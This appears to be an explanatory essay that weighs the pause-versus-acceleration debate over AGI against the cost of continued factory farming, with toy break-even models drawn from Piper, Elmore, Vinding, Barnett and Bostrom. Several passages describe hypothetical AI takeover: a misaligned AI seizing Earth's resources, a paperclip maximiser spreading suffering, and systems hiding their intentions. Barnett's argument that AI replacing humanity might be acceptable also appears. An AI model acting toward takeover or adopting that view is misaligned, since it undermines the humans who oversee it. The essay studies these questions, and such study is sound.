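So far q has covered any way in which the arrival of AGI could end factory farming, and human extinction is one of them. Let p be the chance that AGI causes human extinction, and r the chance that humanity ends factory farming if it survives. Then

**q = p + (1 − p)·r**

If p is 0.1 and r is 0.5, q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A one-year delay therefore adds 0.55·S in farming. Of this, 0.45·S comes from the chance that people would have survived and closed the farms, and 0.10·S from the chance that they would have died out, which would also have ended farming.

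For an animal in a shed, the two endings might bring the same relief. This makes "catastrophe" ambiguous in arguments about animals, because whether extinction counts as a loss or as an end to farming depends on the side of the break-even condition. Animal advocates who call extinction a catastrophe must have something besides farming in mind, such as the loss of human lives or of the good people could do for animals later.

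V also has to include any farming that survivors would continue. If a delay removes one percentage point of extinction risk and r is 0.5, the delay adds half a percentage point to the chance that factory farming outlasts the arrival of AGI. If farming then continued for a century at its present scale, the expected extra farming would be half a year, nearly as much as the 0.55 years from the delay itself. If it continued for 10,000 years, the expected extra farming would be 50 years.

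Human extinction might not end animal farming permanently. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* suggests that predators would soon kill most domestic animals, but that another species might one day build a technological civilisation and start farming again. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

### Why pessimists may still want to go slowly

People who see no value in survival can still fear a powerful AI, because it could bring about something worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, argues in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that survival doesn't guarantee a utopia and that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concludes that AI should be a priority for suffering-focused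 altruists as well as for those who hope for a wonderful future.

The group's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides these risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing another goal, as factory farming is a side effect of producing cheap meat. Agential s-risks come from powerful beings deliberately causing harm. Natural s-risks, such as wild animal suffering, occur without anyone's involvement.

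Let B be the badness of such an outcome, and Δs the amount by which a delay lowers its probability. If V is zero, the delay is worthwhile when

**Δs·B > q·D·S**

Suppose that AGI could lock in cruelty as bad as 10,000 more years of factory farming. With q at 0.55, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the chance of this by more than 0.0055 percentage points. If the cruelty were as bad as a million years of factory farming, a reduction of more than 0.000055 percentage points would be enough. This argument has the same structure as Bostrom's, except that the length of the future now makes it more urgent to avoid a bad future than to avoid having no future.

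The argument therefore has some of the same problems as Bostrom's. A society can be cruel for 10,000 years only if it survives that long. At the extinction risk of 20% per century that Thorstad considered, it would last about 400 years on average, which raises the required reduction to about 0.14 percentage points. Arguments that rely on tiny probabilities of enormous suffering can also be accused of fanaticism, and they can support more than one conclusion. In *AAAI*, Beckers discusses the worry that an AI might cause extreme human suffering alongside the worry that humans might cause extreme suffering to an AI, and he finds problems in the philosophy behind both.

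A delay can also reduce the risk of extinction while making an s-risk more likely. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that any effort to secure a long happy future also raises the chance of a long miserable one. Suppose a delay lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and a surviving humanity has a 5% chance of locking in cruelty. The overall chance of locked-in cruelty then rises from 4.5% to 4.55%. To prevent that rise, the delay must also lower the 5% chance to just under 4.95%. This small improvement would have to come from better values or institutions, or from AI less likely to cause suffering.

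Technical alignment might not protect animals, because an AI that does what its makers want will treat animals only as well as they want it to. Browning and Veit therefore see a reason to widen moral concern before anyone builds a powerful AI with fixed values. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and Anthis read his analysis as weak evidence that aligned AI would cause more. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* proposes checking whether existing plans for governing AI would actually reduce suffering, including that of animals and artificial minds, and changing those that would not.

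### Why few of these writers welcome extinction

Humans are the only animals known to reason about morality and plan over generations, so they may be the only ones who could help the rest. Without humans, predators and parasites would go on killing for as long as Earth remained habitable. Browning and Veit imagine a future in which people understand ecosystems well enough to manage wild populations for the animals' welfare. They admit that, for now, attempts to change ecosystems usually have harmful side effects.

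People would also have to want to help. 80,000 Hours argued that survival keeps humanity's options open, so later generations could decide whether to expand, even if the future looks doubtful now. Anthis calls this circular because it assumes that later generations would choose well, which is the point in dispute. Tomasik expects that most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Still, Anthis allows that the argument for keeping options open is stronger if most of the extinction risk falls in the next few years, since the altruists who helped avert it might still be around to influence what happened next.

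Human extinction caused by AI could be much worse for animals than extinction caused by a disease that affects only humans, because an AI that took over Earth's resources might kill every animal too. This would be bad to anyone who values the good lives some animals have, but not necessarily to those who want only to reduce suffering. The AI might also spread suffering. Tomasik considers the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would need science and engineering to do this well, so it might experiment on sentient creatures or run suffering subroutines across many star systems. He thinks some AIs of this kind would cause much more suffering than a friendly AI, and others would cause less.

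Moral uncertainty gives pessimists another reason to hesitate. In *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, a forum discussion, one participant asked whether people should become less sure of their values if two-thirds of humanity still disagreed with them after careful reflection. Suppose someone gives 80% credence to a view on which V is −100·S and 20% to a view on which it is +1,000·S. The weighted average is −80·S + 200·S, or +120·S, so survival has positive expected value even though this person thinks it is probably bad. The calculation assumes that both views measure value on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. The same reasoning could give survival a negative expected value for an optimist who gives some credence to a very pessimistic view.

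Even someone certain that survival is bad would have practical reasons not to work against it. Tomasik thinks that trying to stop space settlement would almost certainly fail and would make enemies of people who might otherwise help. He proposes a bargain in which those who want to reduce suffering let others pursue their plans for space in return for stronger safeguards against future suffering. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better by cooperating over many rounds than by betraying each other. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never betrayed the other player first. A bargain would also help if Tomasik is wrong about space, which he thinks is about 30% likely. Magnus Vinding, who has since written about pausing AI, published a book in 2015 arguing that even negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing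 suffering, should not aim for extinction.

Wider moral concern fits easily into such a bargain. Anthis remarks that when he argues for a larger moral circle, nobody tells him that they like to keep theirs small. Other writers hope that people will care about animals once their own needs are met, which would make improving the future for humans the best way to help animals too. Browning and Veit consider this possible but want it tested against projects that help animals directly, because humans have an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Jim Buhler is among those sceptical of it.

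## The pause debate and the cost of waiting (2023 to 2024)

Until 2023, arguments about delaying AI were mostly hypothetical. Then GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, persuaded many people that AGI might be close. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he demanded that a moratorium on large new training runs be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions.

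Both proposals imply harm to animals, though neither was about them. A six-month pause sets D at half a year in the break-even condition. If q is 0.5, the pause adds a quarter of a year of factory farming in expectation. An indefinite pause leaves D unspecified, and much of the later debate was about how large D might become.

### Kelsey Piper's argument for paying the price

The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *The Costs of Caution* (2023) in response to an objection from Josh Cason on Twitter. Cason had told supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses, who might not live long enough to benefit if AI research slowed down. Piper wanted AI companies to move much more slowly, but she thought the objection deserved full consideration.

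1. People and animals are suffering and dying now from problems that better technology could solve.
2. Progress is slow partly because too few researchers work on these problems.
3. AI that could do everything a human scientist does would add an enormous number of researchers.
4. So such AI could bring forward progress that would otherwise take a century or more, and delaying it has victims.
5. Building it quickly, however, risks a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, and more time would make that less likely.
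6. So developers should slow down, even though the victims of delay are real.

Under the first premise, she lists about 150,000 human deaths a day, five million families a year who lose a child under five, hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, and tens of billions of animals on factory farms. She adds that better meat alternatives could let people close the farms. She gives no probability that this would happen, so anyone who applies her argument to animals has to supply q.

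The third premise relies on the fact that a company with enough computing power to train a very capable model can also run many copies of it. Piper imagines hundreds of millions of superhuman biomedical researchers, compared with today's tens of thousands of top human ones. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

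The fifth premise matters most to Piper's argument. She doesn't put a number on the risk, but she says it seems too high if people make little progress on building these systems safely, and that she would be optimistic if they had a lot more time. Her conclusion therefore depends on how much waiting would lower the risk.

Her figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year. Suppose AGI would prevent all of them from the day it arrived, which is much more than she claims, and suppose only people alive now count. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough. This calculation treats all deaths as equally bad, although people who die in an ordinary year are much older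 on average than those a sudden catastrophe would kill. Counting animals makes the required reduction larger, since there are about 400 animals on factory farms at any time for every person who dies in a year. How much larger depends on q and on the weight each animal gets.

Others who generally welcomed new technology reached a similar view. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he assumes by default that scientific progress is good and worries about it are overblown, but he considers AI a big exception because it could change the world so fast. He disclosed that he is married to the President of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader of Piper's essay, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, still favoured caution.

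In the discussion below the essay, someone asked whether people would board an aeroplane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. Another reader thought many might, if the plane were going to a world without disease or scarcity. Two further objections were that the plane offers only a chance of getting there and that nobody can choose to stay on the ground. Farmed animals have no choice either, but for them the alternative to the flight is remaining on farms.

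### Would faster research help that quickly?

Some readers doubted the fourth premise. Scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly, and most of the wait was for human trials and manufacturing. If factors other than the number of researchers often limit medical progress, then a thousand times as many researchers won't produce a thousand times the progress. Defenders replied that AGI could bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040, even allowing several years for trials. It might also find reliable ways to test drugs without human trials, direct factory workers or design robots to do the physical work.

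Even with bottlenecks of this kind, delaying AGI can prolong factory farming by the full length of the delay. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, and cheap cultivated meat then takes ten years to approve, manufacture and sell, so that factory farming ends in 2045. If AGI arrives in 2037 instead, factory farming ends in 2047. The delay prolongs factory farming by less if people can use the extra time to do some of the slow work, such as building cultivated meat factories, or if the bottleneck is so long that ordinary research would have ended factory farming first.

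Piper (2026) returned to the subject in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* and asked where the promised scientific progress was. She accepted that AI had made coding and data analysis vastly easier. But one widely shared result, that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool, turned out to be a fraud. She was asking about the tools of early 2026, while the 2023 argument was about systems that could do all of a scientist's work. A disappointing answer would therefore not refute that argument, but it would be some reason to expect less than a century of progress in a few years.

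### Whether narrower AI could do the work

Karl von Wendt supported a moratorium on AGI and didn't think it had to mean stagnation. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, he argued that specialised programs could deliver most of what people want from AGI. His main example was AlphaFold, an AI system that speeds up medical research by predicting the shapes of proteins. Such a program doesn't need a general model of a world that includes itself, so he didn't expect it to seek power or protect itself as a means to another goal. He thought many narrow systems, working with one another and with people, could cure most diseases and invent new technologies.

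He concedes that an aligned superintelligence could do more, and that building many separate tools might be harder and more expensive. He also concedes that narrow AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or run a dictatorship, and that a network of narrow systems might start to behave like an AGI. He still considers these problems more manageable, because people have to choose what a narrow system works on and apply the results. A commenter compared AGI to stem cells, which can become any kind of tissue but are especially likely to turn cancerous. The adult body keeps roughly one stem cell for every 150 million specialised cells.

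Critics doubted that AI's useful abilities could be separated from its dangerous ones. One forum participant expected AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that could replace workers in many jobs, and thought the same abilities made those agents both useful and risky. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also required other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. Another participant pointed out that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could itself threaten civilisation.

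Narrow AI seems better suited to developing cultivated meat than to ending all disease, because cultivated meat is one kind of product with fairly well-defined technical problems. Let n be the chance that narrow AI would end factory farming anyway by the time a delay began. The expected harm from the delay then falls from q·D·S to (q − n)·D·S. With q at 0.5 and n at 0.2, a one-year delay that removes one percentage point of risk is worthwhile if V exceeds 30·S, down from 50·S.

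Another reader asked Piper why the companies that owned AGI would use it to help the poor. Cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, and there is enough food for everyone, but people who can't pay go without. On this view, poverty is a problem of power, which science can't fix. Farmed animals have even less power than poor people, but cheap cultivated meat could help them without anyone deciding to be generous, as long as shoppers preferred it and governments let companies sell it.

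### What if a pause never ends?

During a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would use open-ended restrictions to hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Earlier moratoriums have had mixed outcomes. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly soon, but the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power.

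The contributor expected a temporary pause on AI to go the second way. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions, so there might never be an obvious moment to resume. Computer chips and training methods would also keep improving during the pause, and developers could combine them as soon as it ended. This "overhang" might cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, and a government that expected this might prefer to extend the pause.

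A long pause would also be hard to enforce. One estimate of the human brain's computing power suggests that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, a decade of technical progress might bring the price back down. The contributor concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government and a global police state.

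Some respondents rejected the link to totalitarianism. One argued that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than live under a totalitarian regime, and that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause would come from shorter or partial restrictions. Another compared the right policy to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory research: developers could build systems that experts had found to be safe, while the ban on dangerous ones stayed in force indefinitely. The underlying disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe was. The contributor found the evidence for a catastrophe abstract and thin, which made the other dangers of a pause seem larger by comparison, and preferred measures such as licences and compulsory liability insurance.

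For farmed animals, the chance that a pause is extended matters more than its planned length. The table applies the two ends of the contributor's range to an illustrative one-year pause that might last twenty years instead. It assumes that q is 0.5 and that the pause removes one percentage point of risk however long it lasts.

| Chance that the pause lasts 20 years | Expected length | Expected extra farming | The pause is worthwhile if |
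|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 year | 0.5·S | V > 50·S |
| 10% | 2.9 years | 1.45·S | V > 145·S |
| 50% | 10.5 years | 5.25·S | V > 525·S |

A twenty-year pause would probably remove more risk than a one-year pause, and so lower the thresholds again. However, the contributor expected the benefits of extra time to diminish. Many longtermists would consider a permanent pause a disaster, because *Astronomical Waste* supports a long delay only if humanity eventually settles space. A permanent pause would not necessarily make factory farming permanent, since campaigners and food scientists could continue their work without AGI.

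### Holly Elmore's case for campaigning

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, researched wild animal welfare for three years at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. She left in 2023 to campaign for a pause and later founded PauseAI US. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she wanted a global halt, ideally under a treaty, to the development of AI more advanced than existing systems until someone had shown how to continue safely. If fifty years passed without progress, she thought humanity might have to give up on the technology.

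She rejected proposals to let development continue and pause at the most useful moment. She argued that anyone who knew exactly when development would become too dangerous would already have solved much of the problem, and that a campaign has to start long before a government is ready to act.

Her judgement that AI matters more than animals was only part of why she changed cause. In July 2023 she asked for $85,000 on Manifund, a platform for funding projects, and wrote that she had already stopped believing wild animal welfare was a promising cause. She had worried about AI for years but lacked the skills for technical research. The open letter gave her something she felt able to do, because she had experience as an organiser and hardly anyone in AI safety was trying to build public support. She called overhang the most serious technical objection to a moratorium, but still favoured one because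 she didn't think researchers were on course to solve alignment without more time.

Concern for animals remained part of Holly Elmore's reasoning. "Existential safety is every person and every animal's safety," she wrote in her Future of Life Institute profile.

Elmore gave a more distinctive reason in *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. Biologists can infer something about what another animal feels because its brain shares an evolutionary history with ours, but a language model has no such history. If it has feelings, they may be unrelated to the words it produces, so developers could be creating minds that suffer without anyone being able to tell. She also thinks it is wrong to create a life of suffering but not wrong to leave a happy life uncreated, so waiting looks much better to her than to someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds.

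One reader raised a problem familiar from animal advocacy, where people who give up beef for chicken kill many more animals because each chicken provides so little meat. Developers kept from building larger models by a pause might run many more copies of smaller ones, and total suffering could rise if the smaller ones suffer too. Elmore accepted that this was possible in principle, but she thought the extra time was worth more. She also thought a simple message would persuade more people, just as the public understands vegetarianism but not a diet that allows certain wild-caught fish and forbids chicken.

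### Magnus Vinding's doubts

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) prioritizes reducing suffering. He does not oppose campaigning for a pause and thinks a reasonable person could decide that it is worth doing. But he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering, partly because the same people could instead work on preventing the worst outcomes AI might cause or persuade others to take s-risks more seriously. He also thinks that, on almost any impartial view of ethics, it is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and he finds most pause advocates overconfident.

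Vinding also objects to the way people talk about "doom", as if losing control of AI were bad and keeping it were good, because humans who kept control could still cause suffering on an enormous scale. He cites Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would cause less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AGI.

A probability that close to even greatly weakens the suffering-focused case for a pause. Suppose the amount of suffering in futures with controlled and uncontrolled AI differs by B, and there is a 52% chance that the uncontrolled future is worse. Keeping control then prevents, on average, 0.52·B − 0.48·B, or 0.04·B. A one-year pause that lowers the risk of losing control by one percentage point prevents 0.0004·B. With q at 0.5, that outweighs the extra factory farming only if B exceeds 1,250·S, compared with 50·S for someone certain that uncontrolled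 AI would be worse. Vinding doesn't mention the animals who would remain on farms during a pause, and Elmore doesn't weigh them in arguing for one.

He concludes that preventing horrific futures under AI control is about as urgent as preventing them under human control. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that he hadn't justified the equality. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity, so it could probably cause far more suffering. If so, B is much larger when uncontrolled AI is the worse of the two, and the case for a pause would be stronger than a 52% chance implies.

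Another participant worried that a pause would give more groups time to build AGI, and that conflict between their systems could cause vast suffering. The critic answered that a proper pause would include a worldwide taboo on AGI research, leaving as few people working on it as now work on eugenics. The other participant still expected groups that were behind to use the pause to catch up on existing research and build the infrastructure they would need when it ended.

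## The arguments for building AGI sooner (2024 to 2026)

Piper accepted that delay has victims but still wanted AI companies to slow down. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has since co-founded an AI start-up, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that the usual case for delay depends on favouring the human species for its own sake. Without that preference, he thinks, the interests of people alive now carry much more weight, and speed usually serves those interests better. Bostrom's 2003 article had given longtermists their main argument for patience, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) presents a model in which an early launch is often best for people alive now.

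### Whether an AI takeover would leave an empty future

An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation. An AI that wiped out humanity would still exist, and might settle the galaxy. Barnett argues that this future could be about as valuable as one run by humans if the AI and its successors had experiences or preferences that matter morally. "Astronomical Waste" therefore applies directly to the asteroid but not to AI.

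In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he calls the death of eight billion people a devastating tragedy, but "not on a cosmic scale". He compares AI replacing humanity to one generation replacing another, because in both cases everyone alive at the start dies, which is very bad, and someone else carries on.

This would shrink V in the break-even condition, because the future after a catastrophe would still have value. Suppose a human future would last a billion years, and an AI civilisation would be 99% as good. V is then 1% of the value of the human future, or ten million years' worth, and removing one percentage point of takeover risk is still worth a delay of 100,000 years. The longtermist case for delay fails only if the expected difference in value between the two futures is extremely close to zero, or negative.

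Barnett defends something like this because he sees no evidence favouring either the possibility that an AI civilisation would create far more value than a human one or the possibility that it would create far less, and he doubts that anyone can predictably influence what happens in billions of years. One critic had pointed out that bringing AI forward by a year adds only about one part in ten billion to the resources a civilisation could eventually use, so a longtermist should care much more about who controls those resources. Barnett answered that the effects of who has control might fade over time, in which case the choice should depend on short-term effects. Another participant thought the first generation to build AGI would influence the distant future far more than the millionth, which seems right if values can lock in.

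### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Animal advocates accuse people who ignore the suffering of chickens of speciesism, and Barnett makes the same accusation against longtermists who assume that a future run by humans must be better than one run by AI. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for human control by showing that AIs would lack consciousness or have worse goals, but he thinks hardly anyone has done so.

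He points out that many effective altruists are functionalists, who think a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, so it would be odd for them to feel sure that an AI more sophisticated than a human brain had no experiences. He also thinks humanity sets a low bar for AI's goals. People run factory farms, have a long history of slavery and genocide, and spend most of their money on themselves. AI developers select systems for being helpful and kind to users, which is rather different from how evolution selected humans.

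Barnett's main reasons for building AGI sooner are medical and economic. Humanity's treatment of farmed animals such as chickens makes it harder to assume that human control is good for other beings, but it doesn't show that an AI would treat those animals any better.

Several critics thought he had shifted the burden of proof. The claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one is a strong one, and calling doubters speciesist doesn't support it. An AI could have experiences that matter without having goals worth achieving. It might be able to suffer and still fill space with something worthless, neglecting even its own welfare.

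One critic answered the charge of speciesism by imagining three groups of newcomers:

- humans very much like us;
- humans with a hereditary and unshakeable wish to maximise the number of paperclips, who care about nothing else except as a means to that;
- aliens who differ from us in almost every way but have something like our concepts of pain, happiness and altruism, and take them about as seriously as we do.

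He would be almost equally happy with the first and third groups and quite unhappy with the second, although its members are human. If the aliens were considerably more altruistic than us, he would prefer them to humans. His preference depends on moral concern rather than species. This is a good answer to the charge, but it leaves open whether real AIs would be more like the aliens or the paperclip maximisers. Barnett expects training on human data to give them recognisably human concepts, while his critics think a misaligned system could have almost any goals.

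### Whether uncertainty favours waiting

If nobody knows what AIs would value, it may be sensible to find out before handing over power that people can't take back. One commenter thought that making utopia two percentage points more likely was far more important than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett objected that the same reasoning would have told people to delay the industrial revolution. The commenter was willing to accept that, since a good outcome doesn't show that caution was unreasonable beforehand. (For animals it isn't even clear that the outcome was good, because industrial methods made factory farming possible.)

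A pause might also be good for AIs. A reply to *A reflection on the posts I have written* grants Barnett's assumption that AI minds matter as much as human ones, but suggests that this could be a reason to build them carefully. Developers could use the time to study which traits help agents form peaceful coalitions, how to avoid antisocial instincts, and whether the first powerful systems would start out in a race against one another. Developers could also make AIs kind to humans, because humans already exist and have plans they couldn't carry out if they died.

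Barnett concedes that a short pause of known length might do some good if it were devoted to this work and had no other drawbacks. He doubts that a real pause would meet those conditions. Researchers might use the time to make AIs more obedient to existing interests, and enforcement could require large-scale surveillance and coercion. He also estimates that setting medicine back ten years could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. That figure looks too high, since elsewhere he counts about 680 million deaths from all causes in a decade.

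Another critic accused Barnett of moving between three claims: that extinction might be acceptable if it produced more well-being, that harm to humanlike AIs matters as much as harm to humans, and that AI's benefits to living people outweigh its risks to them. The critic found the last two reasonable and the first monstrous. Barnett rejects the first, but his argument about successors makes extinction count for less, so the worry has some basis.

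His view of AI minds is more common among effective altruists than he suggests. In a survey quoted in the replies to *A reflection on the posts I have written*, 22.2% of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds, and about 47% disagreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. The survey didn't ask whether an AI takeover would be acceptable, and someone who expects most future minds to be digital may be especially anxious to design them well.

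### What people alive now stand to gain

Barnett's other argument is that, if AGI could cure ageing, delaying it would deprive many people alive now of the chance of a much longer life. This argument doesn't depend on AI successors having any value. He suggests that someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15% has good personal reasons to favour acceleration, while delay makes sense for someone who puts it above about 50%. Between those figures, the choice depends more on how averse to risk the person is.

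These thresholds are for the total risk, not Δp, the part that a delay would remove. In Barnett's example, AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year pause would halve this, so Δp is one percentage point. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in all. If AGI could have saved them, the pause would lead to the deaths of 8.3% of the world's population to reduce the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point.

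To save as many lives as it would lose, the pause would have to reduce the risk by 8.3 percentage points, or about 0.8 points a year. That is impossible if the total risk is 2%. If the total risk is 15%, the pause would have to eliminate more than half of it, and if it is 50%, only a sixth. The critic whose earlier estimate Barnett had borrowed agreed that a pause is not worthwhile if it removes less than about one percentage point a year and future lives are given no weight. But he expected a pause to remove notably more, and he also cared whether humanity went extinct.

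Age makes a difference too. A 25-year-old man in the United States has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, which Barnett considers comparable to the chance that AI kills him in that time. Barnett's critic, who was in his mid-twenties, put his own risk from AI higher and thought slowing down was very much in his own interest. He said he would feel differently if he expected to die of old age within five years.

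### Bostrom's simplest model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The surgery carries a much larger immediate risk than the small daily risk of going untreated, but the daily risk never goes away, and successful surgery would give the patient many healthy years.

He assumes that people alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that everyone's chance of dying each year falls to about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy young adult in a rich country. At a constant rate of 0.07%, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. If the only alternative is never to launch it, launching raises life expectancy when

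**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

or when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for instance because it couldn't halt ageing, the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. People may also value the 1,000th year of life less than the 50th. Bostrom allows for this with a standard measure of risk aversion from health economics. His middle value for this measure lowers the highest worthwhile risk from 97% to about 93% when applied to fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years.

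### How long it pays to wait

Few people think the only options are launching AGI today and never launching it, so Bostrom considers delay. He assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. Waiting is better as long as the safety gained in the next year is worth more than the lives lost during it.

Let p₀ be the risk at the start, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk falls by a proportion g each year, let k = −ln(1 − g), which expresses the same decline as a continuous rate. The best launch date is then

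**t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

and if the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once. The table applies it to several cases.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | launch now | launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
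| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits are justified when the danger is great and safety research makes moderate progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk hardly falls. At the AI Impacts survey's median risk of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work would remove about a fifth of the remaining risk each year, or about two percentage points in the first year.

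That requirement is probably too strict for short delays. The formula assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the population a year. The actual rate starts at about a third of the assumed rate because deaths are concentrated among the old, and the gap narrows over several decades as today's young people grow old. With the actual rate and a 10% starting risk, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

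Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are, usually lengthens the best wait in this model because it shrinks the value of very long lives. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% extends the best wait from about eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best. Even if later life were infinitely good, waiting would still be worthwhile at these rates whenever the risk was above about 34%, because it would improve the chance of reaching that life.

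These averages hide conflicts between different people's interests. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour speed more than his basic calculation does.

### The case for a short, late pause

Researchers may learn more about safety once they can examine the system they want to launch. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, then 5% and finally 2%.

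Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, and the first burst lasts four months and lowers it to about 13.4%. A further year at the second rate lowers it to 10%, so a 16-month pause halves the risk. Waiting another year would remove only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die during that year, so in the model it is better to launch after 16 months than to wait.

This favours slowing down near the end much more than slowing down now. It can even favour hurrying towards AGI to reach the period when safety work is most productive. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, AGI would normally become available after five years, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

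Basing the launch date on test results can work better than fixing it in advance. If developers launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, they avoid some unnecessary waiting and some disasters. This only works if they are willing to hold off on launching when a test goes badly.

Medical progress without AGI would reduce the risk of dying while waiting for it. If people were confident that such progress would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

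Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy. A pause could come too early, drive the work into secret military projects or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the leading companies are at most a few months apart, which leaves little time for those precautions.

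### An extension for farmed animals

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the model, along with digital minds, aliens and other subjects he calls arcane. None of the equations include animals. He mentions them once, in the introduction, where he says that a world without superintelligence contains widespread suffering among humans and animals.

They could enter in two places. The first is the familiar cost of waiting, q·D·S, for the farming that continues in the meantime. The second is what happens to animals after the launch. Let C be the expected animal suffering after an AI catastrophe and H the expected animal suffering if humanity survives, both counted from the end of the delay. A delay that lowers the risk by Δp is better for animals when

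**Δp·(C − H) > q·D·S**

The sign depends on whether C is larger than H. If a misaligned AI would spread suffering on a vast scale while surviving humans would close the farms, C is larger, and caution helps animals if the gap is big enough (more than 50·S in the earlier example of a one-year delay). If extinction would end farming but survivors would continue it, H is larger, and delay harms animals twice.

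Whether the first term exceeds the human loss from waiting depends partly on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. There are nearly three animals on factory farms for every person, so with q at 0.5, a one-year delay adds about 1.4 animal-years on factory farms per person. In Bostrom's model, at a 10% risk and with no progress on safety, each person loses about 30 years of life expectancy from a year's delay. If a year on a factory farm is as bad as a year of human life is good, counting animals increases the total loss by only about 5%. But if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the human loss is about a third of a year, and the harm to animals is four times as large.

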